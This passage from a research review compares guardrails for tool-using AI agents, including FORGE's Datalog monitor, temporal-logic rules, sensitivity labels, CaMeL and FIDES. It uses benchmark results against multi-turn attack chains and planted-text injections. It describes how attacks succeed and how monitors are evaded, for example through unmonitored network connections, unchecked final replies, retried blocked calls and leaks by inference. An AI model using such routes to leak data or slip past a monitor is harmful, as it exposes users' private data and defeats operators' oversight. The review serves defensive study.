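ReDiR was tested on three small models with MT-AgentRisk, a collection of harmful tasks split over several messages. On 295 tasks involving tools not used in training, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded fell from 41–63% to 0–7%. With a judge that keeps running notes, like the one described above, the share was 16–34%. ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while the judge wrongly refused five.

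These are the best results of any defence here, but they come from an easier test than STAC. Li and colleagues found that 27.4% of the messages produced by MT-AgentRisk's method looked harmful by themselves, compared with none of STAC's in the same environments. Zero refusals in 50 tasks is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. When Dai and colleagues hid the attack among as many as eight harmless requests, it succeeded at most 10% of the time, but they did not let an attacker search for ways around the defence. ReDiR needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't install it.

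### What the results mean for guardrails in code

The attackers in these experiments could try again, as real attackers usually can. In STAC's main test, the attacker also had less typical advantages. It knew what data the environment held, could fabricate the agent's history and gave the agent instructions as its user. A user who is allowed to delete a company's files doesn't need to trick an agent into deleting them. Attacks by users matter most when the agent has more access than they do, as with the data agents that log in through one shared account.

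The success rates also don't measure how hard it is to find a chain. Li and colleagues repaired or discarded chains that didn't run, so 91.2% is the success rate for chains already known to work. None of these experiments measured the share of harmful goals that an agent can still reach through permitted calls, which is the figure an operator with guardrails needs.

The experiments tested warnings, filters and judges as defences, but no fixed rules in code. Li and colleagues mention user confirmation for destructive actions as a possible defence, but did not test it. Such a rule would interrupt the attack on the compressed document at the last step, even if the conversation had made that step seem natural. It wouldn't need to detect the chain, because deleting many files at once is risky whatever came before. The invented support agent is harder to stop this way, because its last step is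 to comment on a ticket, which is its normal job.

A code rule that blocks some chains may still leave others open to an attacker. The searches took place without such rules. An attacker who met one would look for another route, just as STAC's second step repairs a chain when a call fails. The leaks through permitted domains and the fake coffee shop show that such routes can exist in real products.

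Writing the policy into the instructions doesn't fill this gap. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave shop agents a written policy that explicitly prohibited what a persistent user wanted, such as a refund to an unapproved destination. Two existing defences reduced the agents' failures by only 8% to 9% on average. The agents failed more often when the user first had them complete an unrelated, legitimate task, which suggests that even a genuine history of cooperation makes an agent easier to mislead.

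The experiments show that an operator can't rely on the agent to notice what per-call checks miss. If every call passes the checks, the model's judgement is the only safeguard left, and it failed often in the older tests and sometimes in the newest ones.

Enforcement outside the model can be much stronger, but it can also stop legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a tool-call guard that its developers verified with Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs. Across six areas of work, the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%. The attack figures cover direct attacks in general, not chains specifically. In travel, finance and law, no direct attacks or legitimate tasks succeeded with the guard in place.

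## Rules that check the whole history of a run

A guardrail must keep some record of the run to distinguish a proper reply on a support ticket from a leak. Available designs range from a short checklist for each session to a full graph of which events influenced which others.

### At most two of three powers

The simplest design is a rule of thumb. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent can have within a session:

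- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent may have at most two of the three properties. If it needs all three, a person or an equally reliable check must approve its actions. The list closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which Meta credits, but property C also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files.

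An agent can change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then gain that access and permanently lose its ability to communicate externally.

The support agent needs all three properties to do its job, so a person would have to approve every comment it posts. Meta acknowledges that people may approve such requests blindly, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

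The rule is coarse because it depends on what an agent could do, not what it does. Telling a customer that a parcel will arrive on Friday takes the same three powers as posting a list of debtors. An agent that reads only trusted text has only B and C, so the rule would let it post an employee's list of debtors in the wrong ticket without supervision. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes.

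### A graph of what influenced what

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed design called FORGE, a monitor that treats the agent as an untrusted component. An earlier version appeared in February 2026 under the name PCAS. FORGE wraps the functions that an agent's software uses to call the model, run tools and make web requests. The wrappers record what happens and hold each action until the monitor returns a verdict.

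The record is a graph whose points are events, such as a user's message, a tool call or a tool's result. An arrow runs from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it. A message from the model is treated as depending on everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts it used. This may add unnecessary arrows and cause unnecessary refusals, but it is safer because a missing arrow can hide a leak.

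When several agents work at once, a graph can rule out influences that an ordinary log can't. Suppose one agent reads customer records at 10:00 and another answers a question about opening hours at 10:01. The records come before the answer in the log, so they might have influenced it. The graph has no path connecting them, so the answer can go out.

When an agent attempts an action, FORGE does the following:

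1. It finds the message that led to the action and waits until the graph includes everything that message depends on.
2. It gathers facts about the action, the user's verified identity and the relevant part of the graph.
3. It evaluates the policy on those facts. A rule that denies the action overrides any rule that allows it, and if no rule applies, the operator's default does.
4. It runs the action or refuses it. After a refusal, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

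### The support agent under a history-based rule

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". A policy that stops private data from leaving through a ticket could look like this:

```
Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).
Deny(a)    :- OutsiderCanRead(a), Private(a).
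```

An event is private if it is a customer record or depends on another private event. This definition is recursive, so the label spreads along a chain of dependencies of any length. The monitor denies a private action if an outsider can read its result.

Here is the earlier run again, under this policy:

| Step | Event | What the policy derives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the new ticket | Not private | Allow |
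| 2 | It fetches customer records 1 to 50 | The result is private | Allow |
| 3 to 41 | It fetches the other 1,950 records | The results are private | Allow, 39 times |
| 42 | The model drafts a summary of who has unpaid bills | The draft depends on the records, so it is private | None, since nothing has left |
| 43 | The agent posts the summary on the ticket | The comment depends on the draft, and an outsider can read the ticket | Deny |

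FORGE can determine that the records were in the model's context at step 42 without examining the model's reasoning. It therefore doesn't have to recognise that the summary is about debts, or that the model inferred them from staff notes. The verdict is the same whether the ticket contained hidden instructions or the agent made a mistake. Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a more permissive rule that denies a send only if untrusted text also influenced it. That rule could allow a mistaken send in a run with no outside text.

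The policy still depends on the operator knowing that outsiders can read tickets. The company in the example thought of tickets as internal. If it made the same mistake when defining `OutsiderCanRead`, the monitor would allow the comment despite having a complete history of the run.

A bigger problem is that this policy also blocks proper replies. To tell customers where their parcels are, the agent has to read their records, and every comment it then writes is private. A better policy tracks whose data each event contains:

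```
About(e, c) :- RecordOf(e, c).
About(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), About(d, c).
Deny(a)     :- Comment(a, t), OpenedBy(t, p),
               About(a, c), c != p.
```

The last rule denies a comment on a ticket that customer `p` opened if the comment may contain data about anyone else. An agent can now reply if it looks up only that customer, but not if it fetches 50 records, even if its reply mentions only the right parcel. The company would therefore need a tool that looks up one customer at a time. The policy would also allow the agent to show customers what staff had written about them, which the company may not want.

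### What FORGE stopped and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to text planted to redirect them. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each, with GPT-4o. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model resist attacks.

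| Defence | Attacks that took effect | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| A language model picks the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, judging the whole context | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, judging each argument | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |

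The policy in the third row blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, and keeps confidential data from unauthorised recipients. It stopped almost every attack but also prevented more than half of the ordinary work.

The policy in the last row checks whether the user asked for this type of action and where its target came from. An agent that has read a hostile email can still pay an account whose number came from the user.

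Some requests don't name their target. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the directory listing and compares it with the agent's choice. With this check alone, the agent could delete the right file, list the files again, and then delete the second-largest file because it was now the largest. A further rule therefore blocks a deletion if any listing in the run shows a different file as the largest.

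This policy still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tool filter in the second row is much simpler and prevented fewer, so it might suit an operator who can tolerate a few successful attacks. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models resist more attacks by themselves, which would reduce FORGE's benefit but not necessarily the number of tasks lost. The attacks were not tailored to FORGE, and Palumbo and colleagues did not test it on chains like STAC's, in which every step before the last looks harmless.

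In the table, all the attacks that still took effect under FORGE aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE didn't check the answer because giving it isn't a tool call. This gap could be serious in a chat product, since Agentforce and Superhuman leaked data through images in their replies. An operator would have to make the monitor check replies too.

FORGE did less harm to ordinary work when its rules described the agent's job. Palumbo and colleagues translated the companies' written rules in a customer-service benchmark into Datalog and tested three models. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The monitor stopped agents from taking actions such as adding bags nobody had asked for, and the agents often went on to finish the task correctly.

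In another test, agents researching drug safety needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. They answered every question correctly either way.

The median verdict took under a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. Most of the delay comes from the extra calls to the model after a refusal. In the drug-safety test, the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

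### Rules about order and number

Some sequences of actions are harmful because of their order. Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE on a coding agent that may publish code only after a security scan. The scan must come after every edit it covers, so the agent can't scan the code, add a flaw and then publish it. Another rule adds up the lines changed since the last successful scan and blocks further edits once the total passes 1,000. This limit resets after each successful scan rather than daily.

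Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, published in July, offer a language designed for such rules. It builds on temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. The letter G means "always" and F means "at some point from now on". One of their examples says that an agent must eventually cite a source after every search:

$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite}).$$

The language can also require an agent to use one tool before another, or limit how many times it uses a tool. An operator could limit the support agent to one customer lookup per ticket, which would have stopped the invented run at step 3.

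Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures with 2 to 50 steps, using artificial arithmetic tools. They scored each run by the share of the rules it satisfied, giving more weight to important ones, and compared three conditions:

- No enforcement: the software only scores the finished run.
- Block and warn: the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
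- Soft block: the agent can't override a block, and the software ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
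| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five of the seven models, and the agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. The soft block lowered the scores of three models, mainly because runs that ended early missed their remaining required steps.

These scores measure how well an agent follows a procedure, not how much harm the software prevents. A run that stops before a leak is a success for security but could get a low score. Block and warn had the best average but would be a poor defence against an attacker, who could instruct the agent to repeat the call.

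Temporal rules also don't record where data came from. A limit of one lookup per ticket stops the agent from collecting 2,000 records, but the agent could still look up the wrong customer and post that person's data.

### The combined sensitivity of a set of tools

The compositional policies of Schneider and colleagues, also from July 2026, can refuse a chain before it starts. They use each tool's sensitivity rating, from Public up to Restricted. The rating of a session is the highest rating of the input data ($C_0$) and of any tool in the chain:

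$$C = \max(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_n).$$

In the default mode, the software rejects the chain if any tool has a lower rating than the session. The more permissive "taint" mode allows tools with different ratings in the same chain, but still prevents sensitive data from reaching a tool that sends data out.

Adding a tool can only make the session's policy stricter. The software has to check all the tools together, because three tools can conflict even if every pair is compatible. If one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

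The software also rates the sensitivity of each piece of data as the agent reads it. In one example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries. The software allows the query but raises the session's rating to Confidential. When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks the upload and ends the session.

This needs much less bookkeeping than FORGE because it keeps one rating for the whole session, but it also blocks a great deal. When Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of the 16 policies in their test catalogue, the default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples, and the taint mode rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes.

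Those figures count possible combinations, not tasks, so they don't show how much work a company would lose. It would probably lose all of the support agent's work. If customer records are Confidential and outsiders can read tickets, the software would reject the pair of tools before the first ticket arrived.

Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long workflows into smaller chains. One session could read the records and another could write the reply. But something then has to carry the answer between the sessions, and someone has to decide what that answer may contain.

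### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to all these systems is that labels spread until the agent can hardly do anything. The label on a session or a model's message can become more restrictive but not less, and a long run will usually involve private or untrusted data. Two systems from 2025 addressed this by keeping such data away from the model that plans the work.

In CaMeL, a model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the software then checks individual tool calls based on where their data came from. Outside text can't add a step because the plan doesn't depend on what the tools return. But the agent can't adapt to what it finds, so it would struggle with a request to do everything on a to-do list.

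*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, FIDES, which is designed to be more flexible. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary as a chat message. FIDES stores the emails under a name, such as `#read_emails_0`, and the planning model receives only that name. A separate model without tools reads the emails and writes the summary, which FIDES also stores under a name. The planning model then sends the summary without reading it. A hostile email might distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient.

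The stored text keeps its labels. One kind of label lists who may read the data, and text that draws on two sources may go only to people on both lists. This works well for the support agent. If only staff and the customer concerned may read each customer's record, then only staff may read a summary of two customers' records, so the agent can't post it on either customer's ticket. The agent can still send a customer a reply based only on that customer's record.

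The planner can read a stored text if it needs to in order to decide what to do next, but the text's labels then apply to the planner's whole context. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. The policy that blocked more than half of the ordinary tasks in FORGE's test came from FIDES, but Palumbo and colleagues ran it with AgentDojo's standard agent, without the planner that hides text. The result therefore fairly measures the policy but not FIDES as a whole.

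Even with hidden text, systems like CaMeL and FIDES can reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%, according to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it ignores the work of approving risky actions, which a company that cares about security would otherwise give to people. A labelling system needs a person to approve only the actions it can't show to be safe.

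Prudentia is an agent that runs on top of FIDES and has access to the labels and policies, so it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each resulting action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than ten actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. However, the user must judge the email correctly, because one mistaken approval covers every task in it.

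### Deciding what may be released

A support agent is useful only if it can send some private information outside the company, so someone has to write exceptions to the rules. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users lower the confidentiality of a whole text, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Prudentia instead prompts the user to approve each call that would release private information.

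FORGE can also pass the decision to a language model. In one demonstration, a manager's agent asks whether an employee named Alex is free for a meeting. Alex's personal agent drafts an answer that mentions medical appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed client pitch. A FORGE rule uses a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, and blocks it because it does. The second version says only when Alex is unavailable, and FORGE allows it.

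This result is sensible, but the rule is now only as reliable as the model that applies it. Palumbo and colleagues say that missing one phrase would be a privacy breach, and that it is an open question how often the check fails under attack.

FIDES can release information without judging what it means. The operator can restrict the separate model to a yes-or-no answer, and a policy can accept that answer as safe because it carries only one bit. But twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and the labels in FIDES don't reflect this. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the larger type of answer, so two yes-or-no answers still count as one. An operator would also need a running total of the bits released, much like a privacy budget.

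People can also make mistakes when they turn their intentions into rules. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times, then tested each version on 15 runs that the model had not seen. Two versions did as well as the hand-written policy, but the worst completed only 10 runs. Most failures came from rules that refused valid cancellations, in some cases because they demanded a particular reason from every customer, when the policy requires one only from customers relying on travel insurance. The check on the translations had missed these errors because the recorded runs contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed.

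### Actions outside the graph

FORGE guarantees that an agent can't carry out an action its policy denies, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph includes everything that influenced that action. Anderson had already required the check to run on every access. The requirement for a complete graph is new, because a per-call check doesn't need to know about earlier events.

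Both conditions can fail. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE doesn't detect a program that opens its own network connection without using the libraries they wrapped. It can also miss an influence if a single function starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages the wrappers don't record. Antigravity's shell command got around a file restriction in a similar way. A network block beneath the agent helps with the unmonitored connection, because it works regardless of what the data is.

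Shared memory is a more ordinary way to lose track of data. If an agent saves a summary in one session and reads it back in another, the label has to be saved with it. Alex's assistant originally had this problem because one agent with a single memory served Alex, his manager, his project team and an outside client. The researchers split it into four agents with separate memories that could exchange information only through a tool FORGE monitored. This solves the problem, but the operator has to find all the shared memory first.

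### Leaks that no single run reveals

A perfect record of a run would still not be enough for some policies. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches one run step by step and can only stop it. The verdict has to depend on that run alone. The monitor also can't see the future, so it can enforce a policy only if every forbidden run goes irreversibly wrong at some point. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. If $P$ is the set of permitted runs, then for every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ there must be a step $i$ such that

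$$\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P \quad \text{for every continuation } \tau,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the run up to step $i$.

The rule "Never post a comment after reading another customer's record" is a safety property, because the agent can't undo the violation once it has posted the comment. "Cite a source after every search" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't cited a source yet might still do so at the next step. AgentLTL therefore checks rules like this only after the run has ended.

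Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. The strictest such rule, called non-interference, says that what outsiders see must not depend on private data. Suppose two support agents each read whether a customer named Ortiz has paid and then answer someone else's ticket:

| | If Ortiz has paid | If Ortiz hasn't paid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 posts | "Thanks" | "Thanks" |
| Agent 2 posts | "Thanks" | "Thank you" |

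Agent 2 reveals to anyone who knows the code whether Ortiz has paid, while Agent 1 reveals nothing. But if Ortiz has paid, the two agents' runs are identical. A monitor that sees only that run has to give the same verdict on both agents, so it can't allow the harmless one and stop the leaking one. Telling them apart would require knowing what each agent would have posted if Ortiz hadn't paid. Elkoussy and Perez likewise note that their language can't express non-interference.

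A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. The first Datalog policy above does this. It refuses both agents' comments because each agent had already read a private record. Costa and colleagues conclude that full non-interference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after a private read. A support agent under that rule could not send any useful reply.

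FIDES therefore provides a weaker guarantee, which covers data that the agent copies or summarises into a message but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. The fake coffee shop's links relied on that kind of inference. FORGE's argument-level policy may have the same gap. If the user has asked the agent to browse, the policy lets it open an unfamiliar address that doesn't appear to contain data from the run, and a link that stands for a single letter could easily pass that test.
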